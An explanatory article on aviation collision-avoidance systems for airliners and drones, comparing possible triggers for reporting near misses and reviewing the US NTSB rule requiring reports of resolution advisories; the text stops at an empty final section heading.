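# Reporting automatic collision avoidance and near misses in aviation, and how regulators can learn from the reports

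## What does a collision-avoidance system do, and what does it leave to report?

Airborne collision avoidance means keeping two aircraft from hitting each other in the last minute or so before they would collide. Airliners have carried equipment for it since the 1990s. Drones that fly out of their operators' sight now need something similar, and aviation authorities have to decide what they want reported when it acts. Each activation leaves some evidence, such as a pilot's memory, a radio message or a file on a memory card. Reporting rules determine how much of that evidence reaches the people who could change the equipment or the regulations.

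An accident is, roughly, an event that kills or badly hurts someone or wrecks an aircraft. An incident is a less serious event that endangered a flight or could have. A near miss is an incident in which two aircraft pass dangerously close without touching. "Near midair collision" is the formal term for a pass so close that a collision was a real possibility, and rules differ on the distance that qualifies.

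Authorities study near misses because collisions are too rare to learn much from. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly some 75 million hours a year, so that means about one collision every nine years. The rate for small private aircraft in the United States is much higher, at about one in 4 million hours. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near midair collisions ends in an actual collision. But authorities can draw the right lessons from near misses only if these happen for the same reasons as collisions, an assumption that is sometimes doubtful.

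### The layers that keep aircraft apart

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, describes three layers of protection against collisions. First, authorities design routes and limit traffic so that few conflicts arise. For instance, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Second, air traffic controllers watch the aircraft in their sector and instruct pilots to keep a set distance apart. If both layers fail, the pilots or their equipment must avoid the collision at the last moment, and if they fail too, only chance can prevent it.

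Near a small airfield with no controller, pilots ordinarily keep their aircraft apart by watching for each other. Everywhere else, keeping watch is a backstop, and not a very reliable one. A pilot may spot the other aircraft too late, misjudge which way it is moving, or turn the same way as the other pilot at the same moment.

A drone has no pilot aboard to look out, so US rules for small drones require the operator to keep the drone in view, watch the sky around it and give way to every other aircraft. Nobody can do this once the drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). For those flights, the operator must get a waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and show how the drone will find and avoid other traffic, which is called detect and avoid (DAA). According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US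 Congress, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a general rule meant to make these flights routine was still under government review on 3 December 2026.

### How the airliner system works

ACAS (airborne collision avoidance system) is the international standard, and TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system) is the equipment that most airliners carry to meet it. European law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires such a system on aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, but exempts unmanned aircraft.

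TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same units that answer air traffic radar. The delay before each reply gives the range, and the reply usually carries the other aircraft's altitude. Direction is harder to measure accurately, so TCAS recommends climbs and descents, not turns.

From successive replies the software estimates how long remains until the closest point of approach, the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest. For aircraft on a collision course the sum is simple:

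time remaining = range ÷ closing speed

John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed this measure in 1956. It is more useful than distance alone when closing speeds differ. If a jet closing at 900 knots and a light aircraft closing at 150 are each five nautical miles away, the jet arrives in 20 seconds and the light aircraft in two minutes. An alarm set to sound at five miles would be late for the jet and needlessly early for the light aircraft. Two aircraft converging slowly can get very close while the calculated time stays long, so TCAS also alerts inside a fixed distance.

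The system first issues a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. This alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, depending on altitude, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). If the threat persists, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA) 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. An RA is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise limit the vertical speed.

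TCAS chooses an advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. It then evaluates the advisories available in that direction and selects the mildest one that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft needs 400 feet of separation and a descent at 1,500 feet per minute provides it, so TCAS does not issue an advisory for 2,500. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to declare a threat transmits its chosen direction and the second takes the opposite one. Once the aircraft are moving apart, a voice announces "Clear of Conflict" and the pilots return to their assigned path.

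ACAS X, a newer family of systems, replaces the hand-written rules with a table that its designers compute in advance. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table lists a penalty for every possible advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. Collisions add far more to the penalty than disturbing the crew does. According to the FAA, the airliner version gives fewer RAs than TCAS for equivalent protection.

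In either version, the crew decides whether to follow the equipment's advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their RA, and collided with another aircraft. Because RAs are given to the crew, at least one crew knows about each event and can report it. EUROCONTROL finds that in about 80% of cases only one of the two aircraft receives an RA. TCAS also broadcasts the details of every RA it gives. The FAA and others collect these broadcasts, along with the tracks of nearby aircraft, to look for faults in the equipment or the procedures.

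An RA does not necessarily mean there was a near miss. Crowded airspace around airports produces many nuisance alerts, particularly where pilots are safely keeping apart by eye. It is a worse error to assume that no RA means no near miss, because TCAS protects only against aircraft that broadcast their position or answer radio queries. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flying toward each other at the same altitude collided over Mato Grosso, Brazil. Both carried TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the 737's system could not detect it. All 154 people on the 737 died.

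### How a drone does it

Drones fly mostly at low altitude, among gliders, crop dusters and helicopters, many of which are not required to broadcast their position. Detecting aircraft that do broadcast, called cooperative detection, is easier. A cheap receiver can pick up aircraft with ADS-B, a radio system that transmits a GPS position at least once a second, sometimes from miles away, and most of the waivers that GAO examined rely on ADS-B. Non-cooperative aircraft must be detected by other means, each of which has drawbacks. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds. Microphones pick up wind and highway traffic along with propellers. Ground radar works at night, but it limits the operation to one place.

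Sensing is only the start. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, describe the remaining steps for the delivery drone of Amazon Prime Air, where they work. Software links successive detections into a track, an estimate of where the other aircraft is and how fast it is going. It then extends that track in a straight line to predict the closest point of approach. If **r** is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and **w** its relative velocity, and both fly straight, then

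time remaining *T* = −(**r** · **w**) ÷ |**w**|², and predicted miss = **r** + **w***T*

The software classifies each track as a collision threat or not, and a threat sets off an alert and a maneuver.

The drone can reliably detect an aircraft that is not broadcasting only when it is within a kilometer, which leaves less than 20 seconds to avoid a collision. The drone also has little room to dodge, because if it strays far from its route it may encounter a building or another drone. In the simulations by Callari and colleagues, it must stay within 30 meters of its planned path. It moves to the edge of this zone, flies along it, and begins its return 20 seconds after the maneuver started. It does not revise the maneuver on the way.

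The system has to choose the direction of its maneuver carefully, because a camera measures another aircraft's bearing accurately but its distance poorly, and the predicted passing point may be well off. The better of the two methods tested therefore steers away from the whole plane containing both flight paths, rather than from that single point. Across 10,000 simulated encounters, it prevented 955 collisions and caused nine others. Those nine are a reason to record the maneuvers themselves as well as close passes.

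In many drone operations, though, the sensors feed a screen, and a person at a control center steers the drone clear. GAO treats this as the usual arrangement, and software that maneuvers by itself as an addition that some drones have. Whether the person or the software is flying matters a great deal for reporting.

### An encounter between a drone and a helicopter

An encounter is a period in which two aircraft come close enough that one could affect the other's safety. In an invented example, a delivery drone flies north at 30 meters per second, 90 meters above the ground. A helicopter that is not broadcasting flies west at 40 meters per second, 20 meters higher, on a path that will take it directly over the drone. Because their paths are at right angles, the closing speed is 50 meters per second. The timing fits the limits of the Amazon system, but the log entries are guesses at what a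 sensible designer would keep.

| Time | Horizontal distance | What happens | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 900 m | A camera on the drone picks up the helicopter | Time, drone's position, bearing of the object, rough distance, no ADS-B signal |
| 0–6 s | 900 to 600 m | Software builds a track, updating it ten times a second | Estimated position, speed and heading, with margins of error |
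| 6 s | 600 m | Software predicts a 20 m miss in 12 seconds, raises an alert and selects a descent | The prediction, the alert and the chosen direction |
| 6–11 s | 600 to 350 m | The drone drops 30 m below its route | The path commanded and the path flown |
| 18 s | 0 m | The helicopter passes 50 m overhead | Estimated separation, if the camera still has the helicopter in view |
| 26 s | 400 m | The drone starts to climb back | Start of the return |
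| 31 s | 650 m | The drone is on its route again | End of the maneuver |

The log is detailed but less conclusive than it looks. Its distance estimates are the numbers an investigator would most want, but they are also the least reliable. The 20-meter miss is a prediction of what would have happened if the drone had not moved, and the helicopter might have turned anyway. The system also inferred that the object was a helicopter, and Callari and colleagues allow that an apparently stationary "aircraft" may really be the top of a cell tower. If the camera had missed the helicopter, the two could have passed 20 meters apart and the log would show an uneventful delivery.

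The people involved may not have noticed the encounter, in which case they could not have reported it. The helicopter pilot quite possibly never sees the small drone somewhere below the nose. Equipment in the helicopter would not help, because the FAA's table of TCAS thresholds gives no alerts of either kind below 500 feet above the ground, and this helicopter is at about 360. FAA rules also generally keep drones from broadcasting their position by ADS-B, to avoid overloading the frequency. The drone's operator may be supervising other flights, and a late delivery would not alert them, because the maneuver leaves the drone's forward speed nearly unchanged.

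A reporting scheme that relies on pilots' accounts would have no record of this encounter, because such schemes depend on someone seeing the other aircraft and choosing to report it. ABC7 New York's *Helicopter pilot reports 2nd near miss with remote-controlled plane near JFK* (2026) describes a helicopter pilot near John F. Kennedy Airport who told controllers in June 2026 of almost hitting a large remote-controlled plane at 500 feet. If the pilot had been looking the other way, there might have been no report. Even when someone sees the other aircraft, a pilot may decline to give an account. *‘Gender reveal’ stunt pilot slammed after drone mid-air near-miss* (2026), from sUAS News, reports that a light aircraft and a commercial drone came close over Sheffield, England, in March 2026, and that the aircraft's pilot refused to cooperate with the official inquiry.

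The drone in the invented encounter keeps a log of what happened, but it broadcasts nothing comparable to an airliner's RA message. The log therefore stays with the operator until someone opens it or a rule requires the operator to submit it.

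## Which maneuvers and close passes should count as reportable?

In the invented encounter, the drone and the helicopter passed 50 meters apart after software moved the drone out of the way. Whether that event must be reported depends on the reporting trigger, which is the condition a rule sets for requiring a report. A regulator could require a report whenever two aircraft come within a set distance, whenever the system issues an alert, or whenever the drone maneuvers. It could also require one when somebody judges that there was a risk of collision, or only when the system did not detect another aircraft or did not act on it. These triggers capture different events, and an operator who wants to report less can find a way around any of them.

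### How close is too close

Regulators could define reportable close passes by distance, which means the same thing whatever equipment is aboard. This would include passes that no software detected, provided that somebody measured them. But aviation has several definitions of "too close", each made for a different purpose.

The FAA's *Air Traffic Incidents*, a chapter of guidance for pilots, defines a near midair collision as an incident in which coming within 500 feet of another aircraft creates a possibility of collision, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The second criterion depends on the crew's judgment, so they can report a pass at 800 feet if they thought it hazardous. The crew also decides whether to report. Controllers will not treat a casual remark as a report, so the guidance tells pilots to say "I wish to report a near midair collision."

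Engineers who simulate encounters have no crew to ask, so they have to rely on distances alone. By convention, they count a near midair collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Some use far smaller volumes. In the Amazon simulations, Callari and colleagues counted a collision when an aircraft entered a cylinder around the drone 7 meters in radius and 7 meters high. For hot-air balloons, they used a sphere with a radius of 17.5 meters.

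Well clear is a larger separation, meant to keep a collision threat from arising. In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) name F3442, from the standards body ASTM, as the detect-and-avoid standard for smaller drones. The standard sets well clear at 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, and a drone loses well clear when another aircraft is inside both limits.

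For large drones the equivalent standard is DO-365, from the US aviation standards organisation RTCA. It adds time to distance. If the other aircraft broadcasts its position, the drone has lost well clear when the two are within 450 feet vertically, are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and have 35 seconds or less remaining by this formula:

modified time = (range² − 4,000²) ÷ (range × closing speed)

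Range is the horizontal distance in feet, and closing speed is in feet per second. Subtracting the 4,000 feet makes the time reach zero at that distance, which guards against slow convergence, as the fixed distance in TCAS does. In a head-on encounter, the boundary is about 4 nautical miles out at a closing speed of 400 knots and about 1.3 nautical miles out at 100 knots. For aircraft that do not broadcast, the standard omits the time threshold and uses 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically.

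The helicopter passed 50 meters, or 164 feet, above the drone. This is how the definitions would treat that pass:

| Definition | Limits | Does the helicopter's pass count? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA near midair collision | 500 feet with a possibility of collision, or a crew's report of a hazard | Yes, if a collision was possible |
| Near midair collision in most simulations | 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | No |
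| Collision in the Amazon simulations | 23 feet horizontally and 11.5 feet vertically | No |
| Loss of well clear, small drones | 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically | Yes |
| Loss of well clear, large drones, non-broadcasting aircraft | 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically | Yes |

If the drone had stayed on its route, the helicopter would have passed 66 feet above it. Most simulations would count that as a near midair collision, so by that measure the maneuver prevented one. By the FAA's measure it arguably did not, because the aircraft still passed within 500 feet of each other. By Amazon's measure the maneuver made no difference, because there was no collision either way.

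The numbers differ mostly because different people use them. A pilot estimating distance by eye needs a round figure with plenty of room for error. Someone testing software needs an event that comes just short of a collision but happens often enough in simulation to count. The well-clear boundary has to leave time to act, so researchers sized it partly by simulating how often an aircraft that crossed it would go on to a near midair collision if neither side reacted. Large drones also share airspace with airliners, so their boundary must be wide enough to avoid repeatedly setting off RAs in airliners' cockpits. The boundary for non-broadcasting aircraft is smaller in part because the drone must find them with its own radar, and a wider boundary would need a bigger radar.

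None of these distances works very well as a trigger for small drones. US rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet and most aeroplanes above 500, so a drone and an aeroplane can pass 100 feet apart while both obey the rules. Such close passes would be common with helicopters, since more than half of the helicopter observations behind the models that Underhill and Weinert compared were between 500 and 1,200 feet above the ground. A 500-foot trigger would therefore produce many reports of ordinary traffic, as well as reports of any close formation that both sides had agreed to.

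Operators can also easily game a distance threshold. If a camera puts the closest distance at 450 feet, give or take 150, an operator can honestly report a distance on either side of the threshold. An operator can also set the software to stop tracking an aircraft once the danger is over, which leaves no closest distance to report. The rule would need to specify which estimate counts and how operators must treat its margin of error.

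### Reporting every alert

An alert is much easier to count because the software records its time and nobody has to measure anything or form an opinion. The United States uses this kind of trigger for airliners, whose operators must report certain resolution advisories (RAs). For a drone, an alert trigger would capture every case where the system predicted trouble, including those where a person at a control center saw the warning and did nothing.

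Reports triggered by a collision avoidance system's alerts will omit close passes with aircraft that its sensors miss, so a drone with poor sensors can have a clean record despite close passes. The system may also give nuisance alerts, which could be numerous enough to make the reports of real conflicts hard to find.

Operators can also change the number of alerts by adjusting the software, even if the traffic stays the same. An operator who wants fewer reports can have the system wait until another aircraft is closer before alerting. This might be a reasonable correction to an oversensitive system or it might be dangerous, and it is hard to know which in advance. Katz and colleagues describe how small changes to TCAS's rules can have far-reaching effects on both collision risk and the number of alerts, which is why each change needs extensive analysis before approval. A regulator that counts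 alerts would at least need to know the software version and settings behind each count.

The word "alert" needs defining as well. The RTCA standard for large drones has three levels of alert, which are preventive, corrective and warning. If a rule does not specify which levels to report, one operator may report all three and another only the most urgent, and the operator that reports more will look less safe.

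### Counting every maneuver

The public would probably expect operators to report maneuvers, since a drone that swerves to miss a helicopter has plainly had an encounter. A rule that requires a report after every avoidance maneuver would capture successes, which show that the system works and where traffic is heavy, as well as maneuvers that made things worse. It would miss any encounter in which the drone should have moved but did not.

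Avoidance maneuvers can be hard to distinguish from routine rerouting. A drone that dives two seconds after an alert has made an avoidance maneuver, but it is less clear whether rerouting a drone counts as one when the operator sees an aircraft ten miles away on a screen. Operators can exploit this ambiguity by describing avoidance as routine rerouting. A more worrying possibility is that they might set their drones to maneuver less so that they have fewer reports to file. This could cause a collision, while gaming the other reporting triggers mostly makes the data less reliable.

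In spaceflight, SpaceX counts every automatic avoidance maneuver by its Starlink satellites and reports the totals twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. SpaceX volunteered these commitments, and the FCC wrote them into its licensing orders. SpaceX (2026) reported 65,137 maneuvers by its first-generation satellites and 142,015 by its second generation between December 2025 and May 2026. That is 207,152 in six months, or roughly 36 to 46 a year for each satellite.

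The total is so high largely because a satellite moves when the calculated chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million. SpaceX says the industry standard is 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times higher. If the risk had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold every time, all 207,152 maneuvers together would have prevented about 0.06 of a collision. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the risks must have been well above the threshold, but it can't be calculated from the number of maneuvers alone.

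The trend is just as hard to interpret. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports 144,404 maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, up from 50,666 in the previous six months. De Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for maneuvering, so the near-tripling does not show that orbit had become more dangerous. The total for the next six months, before the latest jump, was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). The FCC also asks how many close approaches SpaceX identified, including those that needed no action, but SpaceX's answer gives only the number of maneuvers.

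SpaceX's reports are still useful because they list the ten objects that its satellites dodged most often. One Chinese satellite accounts for 1,809 maneuvers. A similar breakdown for drones might show that one airfield or helicopter route causes a large share of the avoidance maneuvers in a city, and somebody could then move the drone route.

### Asking people whether there was a risk

People can take into account details that a threshold leaves out, such as whether a pilot saw the other aircraft early, or whether two gliders were circling together on purpose. Britain's system for near misses, which it calls Airprox, relies on this kind of judgment and sets no minimum distance. According to Helios' *Class G airprox reports analysis* (2014), a study for the UK regulator, an Airprox is a situation in which a pilot or air traffic staff member believes that the distance, positions and speeds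 of the aircraft may have compromised safety.

The UK Airprox Board, a joint civil and military body, then reviews each report at a monthly meeting and rates the risk. The first four categories are international, and the Board added the fifth in 2011. The descriptions here follow the Board's guide for members, *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019).

| Category | Official meaning | What puts a case there |
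|---|---|---|
| A | Serious risk of collision | Luck played a major part in preventing a collision, because the pilots did not see the danger or could not act in time to help much |
| B | Safety not assured | Chance, misjudgment or inaction cut margins far below normal, or last-minute emergency action averted a likely collision |
| C | No risk of collision | Safety was degraded, but luck or early action kept the aircraft apart |
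| D | Risk not determined | The evidence is too thin or too contradictory |
| E | Normal safety standards | Someone filed a valid report, but the event turned out to be benign |

The Board calls A and B cases "risk-bearing". Members must rate a case on what happened, without speculating about what might have followed or considering how bad a collision would have been. These rules make the ratings more consistent, but they limit what researchers can learn from them about avoidance. A case is a C if a drone turns away in good time from a helicopter that would otherwise have hit it, but it can also be a C if, through luck, the two were never going to meet. Somebody studying avoidance equipment would have to go back to the individual reports to separate these cases.

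The guide also allows for differences in what alarms people. If one pilot was content and the other was not, the Board can conclude that the second was merely concerned by the distance, that the first flew close enough to cause concern, or that the first knowingly flew into conflict.

The UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* for 2024 covers 298 cases, of which 120 were risk-bearing. Ninety of the 298 involved drones or other objects, including balloons, model aircraft and unidentified objects. That was 7% more than in 2023 but well below the peak of 139 in 2018. Half of these drone and object cases (45) were risk-bearing, compared with 36% of the cases between crewed aircraft (75).

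The 90 cases do not establish that drones are especially dangerous. An airliner was involved in 51 of them, typically during takeoff or landing, and its pilots usually saw something only briefly and had no time to maneuver. In a later case, according to UK Airprox Board records, the crew of a Hawk military jet reported passing an object about 25 centimeters long, at an estimated distance of five feet vertically and five meters horizontally. They told the controller it was a drone or a balloon, but the controller had nothing on radar. Radar also showed nothing in a case involving an Airbus A319, and the Board concluded from the reported altitude or description that the object could have been a drone, though such evidence cannot confirm that it was.

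Critics think the Board has been too ready to accept such accounts. sUAS News' *Airprox Reality Check* (2025), an open letter to the Board, concerns a 2024 drone report in which closer investigation found F-15 fighters. It argues that the Board's usual shorter process for drone cases might never have found them, and that more than 800 earlier reports might benefit from the same scrutiny. This one case shows that drone reports include errors that a fuller investigation can find, but not how many of the earlier reports are wrong.

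The Board had enough information to fully evaluate 16 of the drone and object cases from 2024, because a drone operator had filed the report or the Board had traced the operator. It rated only four of the 16 as risk-bearing, compared with 41 of the other 74, by subtraction. Much of the gap is probably due to who was reporting. Keeping a lookout worked best when the drone's operator heard an aircraft coming, found it by eye and moved the drone. Operators flying beyond visual line of sight will not have that advantage.

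These 16 cases also show the main weakness of using judged risk as a trigger for reporting. In 15 of them, the crewed aircraft's pilot never saw the drone and so could not judge the risk. In the other case, the pilot's estimate of the separation differed greatly from the drone operator's. Had reports come only from pilots of crewed aircraft, the Board would have learned of at most one case.

The number of drone near misses depends on how the UK Airprox Board sorts its cases. One of its monthly summaries from 2026 has a separate sheet with ten reports of drones, balloons, models and unknown objects. But an encounter between an identified DJI drone and a light aircraft is in the main table, among the crewed aircraft. Counting drone near misses from the separate sheet alone would therefore include some objects that may not be drones and omit the DJI drone.

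This trigger is easy to game, because a person who does not want to report can decide that there was no risk. The Board can correct for an overcautious report by rating the case E, but it cannot assess a case that nobody reported.

### Reporting failures

Reports of failures would be the most valuable to equipment designers. If a drone's camera missed a helicopter in low sun, they would want to know before it happened again. Requiring reports only for failures would also produce far fewer reports than requiring them for every alert or maneuver, assuming the equipment works well.

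A system cannot log an aircraft it did not detect, so somebody has to discover the failure from other evidence, such as ground radar, a broadcast that the drone's receiver should have picked up, or a complaint from the other pilot. There may be plenty of this evidence near an airport, but none over farmland if the other aircraft is a crop duster that does not broadcast. Perversely, an operator who pays for a second sensor to check the first will find more failures to report than one who does not.

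What counts as a failure is also not obvious. ASSURE's *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements Necessary for Limited Beyond Visual Line* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, simulated what helps a small drone stay well clear of other aircraft. Sensor range and field of view mattered most, and sensor resolution mattered least. The drone's speed and the time it took to start a maneuver were also important. A system that detects a helicopter at 300 meters when it should have detected it at 900 may still avoid it, but has lost most of its time to react. A rule that covers only complete failures to detect an aircraft would leave out these late detections.

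An operator can have fewer failures to report by specifying a less capable system. If the approved system is only specified to detect aircraft ahead of the drone, missing one that overtakes from behind doesn't count as a failure, though the regulator might reasonably care about that encounter.

### Five encounters under five triggers

The encounters in this table are invented. Each involves a small drone flying BVLOS, and the distance trigger is 500 feet.

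| Encounter | What happens | Distance | Alert | Maneuver | Judged risk | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed maneuver | A medical helicopter broadcasting its position is on course to hit the drone. After an alert the drone turns away early, and they pass 1,200 feet apart. | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A needless maneuver | A light aircraft would pass 3,000 feet away. The operator sees it on a screen and steers the drone farther off before any alert. | No | No | Yes | No | No |
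| A missed intruder | A crop duster that does not broadcast passes 150 feet away. The drone's camera never picks it up, and no person notices. | Yes, if someone measures it | No | No | No | Yes, if someone finds out |
| A maneuver that makes matters worse | A helicopter would pass 600 feet away. Software misjudges its path, issues an alert and turns the drone toward it. They pass 90 feet apart while the operator watches on a screen. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording |
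| A close pass with no alert | Software tracks a police helicopter, correctly predicts that it will pass 350 feet away, and issues no alert. The helicopter's pilot sees the drone and is alarmed. | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The encounter in which the maneuver makes matters worse is the only one that would meet most of the triggers. It may not meet the failure trigger, though, because the system did detect the helicopter and act. A rule about failures therefore has to cover wrong actions as well as failures to detect or act.

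The crop duster is the most troubling case. It is reportable on two grounds, distance and failure, but nobody files a report under any of the five because nobody knows the event happened. Only another source of evidence can fix this, not better wording.

The equipment did the most good in the medical helicopter encounter, but a 500-foot trigger leaves that encounter out. The regulator could widen the trigger to the 2,000-foot well-clear distance to include it, but any distance trigger records fewer encounters as avoidance improves. With a little more warning, the drone would have stayed farther away and the encounter would again have gone unreported.

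In the Amazon simulations, Callari and colleagues counted 955 collisions that the better method prevented and nine that it caused. Another 25 encounters ended in a collision whether or not the drone was free to maneuver, and 9,011 ended safely either way. If only passes inside the collision volume were reportable, a regulator would receive 34 reports and none about the 955 prevented collisions. The system would look like a source of collisions, even though it had prevented 28 for every one that still occurred.

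If every avoidance maneuver were reportable, the reports would include all 955 successes and the nine maneuvers that caused collisions, along with every needless maneuver among the 9,011 encounters that were safe either way. These simulated aircraft started on near-collision courses. In ordinary traffic, far more of the aircraft that a drone dodges would have missed it anyway, so a larger share of the reports would describe harmless encounters, as is evidently the case with Starlink.

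The regulator also cannot simply ask operators to leave out needless maneuvers, because a real operator has only a prediction to go on. The table can label maneuvers "needed" or "needless" because its encounters are invented. Operators would be tempted, too, to classify embarrassing maneuvers as needless.

It seems more practical to vary the amount of detail required by the type of event. Software could submit alerts and maneuvers in bulk, with the tracks and settings attached, since a drone moving aside for a distant aeroplane doesn't need a written account. The FAA's monthly encounter form for drone operators might be a place to start. A person would write a fuller report of a very close pass, an encounter judged to risk a collision, or a known failure. Those reports would be few enough for an investigator to read, and the bulk records would supply the successes that the written reports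 leave out.

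## What happened when the United States made collision-avoidance alerts reportable?

Since March 2010, US rules have required aircraft operators to report certain resolution advisories (RAs) from collision-avoidance systems. Until February 2016, operators had to report every RA at high altitude and any RA at lower altitudes that averted a serious danger. Since then, they have had to report only RAs that averted a serious danger, at any altitude.

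The reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. It also acts as a watchdog over the FAA, which both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control. The NTSB wanted to learn of close encounters without relying on the FAA, whose controllers might have caused them.

The rule is paragraph 830.5(a)(10) of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the NTSB has proposed or adopted five versions of it. These versions refer to instrument flight plans, which airlines nearly always file and which place a flight under air traffic control. They also refer to class A airspace, from 18,000 to about 60,000 feet, where controllers separate all traffic.

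| Date | Status | RAs to report on instrument flights | RAs to report in class A airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Proposed, then withdrawn | All | All |
| October 2008 | Proposed | Those requiring "corrective or evasive action" to keep a safe distance | All |
| January 2010 | In force from March 2010 | Those where compliance was necessary to avert a "substantial risk of collision" | All |
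| December 2011 | Proposed, never adopted | As in 2010 | All, unless the only RA was "monitor vertical speed" |
| December 2015 | In force from February 2016 | As in 2010 | No separate duty |

### Why the NTSB wanted the reports

The NTSB first proposed the requirement in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2004), and it has used the same title for every later proposal and rule on the subject. It argued that each RA points to a potential hazard in air traffic control, because an RA occurs only when two aircraft are already fairly close. Quick reports would also let investigators secure the radar and voice recordings. Tom Haueter, who directed the NTSB's aviation safety office, later told Rosenkrans (2011), in *Declaration of Independence*, that the agency wanted the reports because it did not know how many RAs there were and often heard about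 them second-hand.

The 2004 trigger required no judgment, but it would have made many harmless events reportable. For example, a jet climbing fast toward an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft can set off an RA even though its pilots are about to level off. The software projects the climb onward because it has no information about where the pilots intend to level off.

The NTSB withdrew that proposal after public comment and published a narrower one in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's journal of rules and notices. The NTSB considered recording RAs automatically, since the equipment broadcasts them, but judged that too few ground stations could receive the broadcasts. It also doubted that the FAA's internal reporting was reliable, and noted that some worrying encounters did not meet the FAA's criteria for a formal report.

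ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had also pointed out that US rules did not require anyone to notify the NTSB of close encounters in the air. ICAO's own standard covers "near collisions requiring an avoidance [maneuver]". The NTSB described its proposal as consistent with this standard, but the proposal was narrower because it covered only encounters that triggered an RA. A pilot who sees another aircraft out of the window and swerves may not have received one. The current list of reportable incidents in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still has no general entry for avoidance maneuvers made without an RA.

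### The objections

According to the NTSB's final rule (2010), the agency received six comments on the 2008 proposal, five of which warned of an unmanageable number of reports. Four argued that operators would in effect have to report every RA. The wording gave them some reason to think so, because pilots call an RA "corrective" when it tells them to change their climb or descent. An airline could easily have read "corrective or evasive action" as covering all of those RAs.

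In response, the NTSB replaced that wording with the "substantial risk" test. It rejected the volume of reports as a reason not to require them, arguing that if serious encounters turned out to be common, that would itself be a major safety concern. This is a good argument for reporting serious encounters, but the commenters were worried about paperwork for harmless ones. The final rule still required a report of every harmless RA in class A airspace.

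Five commenters wanted the NTSB to rely instead on the industry's voluntary programs, in which airlines and pilots share reports and flight data confidentially. The NTSB replied that these programs filter the data and remove identifying details, making it useless for investigating a particular flight. It also did not want to depend on what outside organizations chose to share. The commenters and the NTSB were partly discussing different uses of the data, since anonymous data is enough to find a pattern across thousands of flights but not to identify which controller an investigator should interview.

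Two commenters said the NTSB should get its reports from the FAA. The NTSB answered that government inspectors had recently documented misclassified incidents and repeated failures to report incidents. One commenter suggested correcting the FAA's procedures instead, but the NTSB has no authority to do that. The NTSB accepted that some events would be reported twice.

Two others feared that investigators would keep asking for flight recorder data, which can require taking an aircraft out of service. The NTSB promised to ask for it only when radar and other evidence was inadequate.

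The last concern was that pilots might not report alerts without the protections that the voluntary programs offer. The NTSB said that it presumed that professional pilots would act in good faith and that it did not intend the rule to prompt enforcement, but this statement gives pilots no legal protection.

### What counts as a substantial risk?

The NTSB conceded that "substantial risk of collision" is "somewhat subjective". It gave examples instead of a precise definition because aircraft can approach each other in too many ways for one definition to fit. An RA may indicate a substantial risk if it commands the maximum vertical speed, or if it reverses from a climb to a descent or vice versa. An encounter may also indicate a substantial risk if the two aircraft end up at the same altitude. Crews need not report an RA during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways if there was no substantial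 risk.

The NTSB also cited the FAA's definition of a near midair collision, with its 500-foot criterion, as an illustration, not a limit. Even so, the definition is a poor guide, because the 500 feet measures how close the aircraft came, while the rule depends on what would have happened if the crew had ignored the RA.

Suppose two airliners are heading for the same point at the same altitude. Both crews follow their RAs, and the aircraft pass 700 feet apart. The rule is meant to capture events like this, but a 700-foot separation does not meet the 500-foot criterion. An airline could easily leave the event unreported, because Rosenkrans told crews they could use the FAA's definition as a general guideline.

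It is hard for a crew to judge whether there was a substantial risk of collision, as the rule requires. They know what instruction they received and roughly where the other aircraft was, but they may not know whether its pilots were about to level off or turn. Radar recordings and the other crew's account would help, but investigators usually collect these after someone has reported the event, so the operator has to assess the risk without them.

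### The first year of reports

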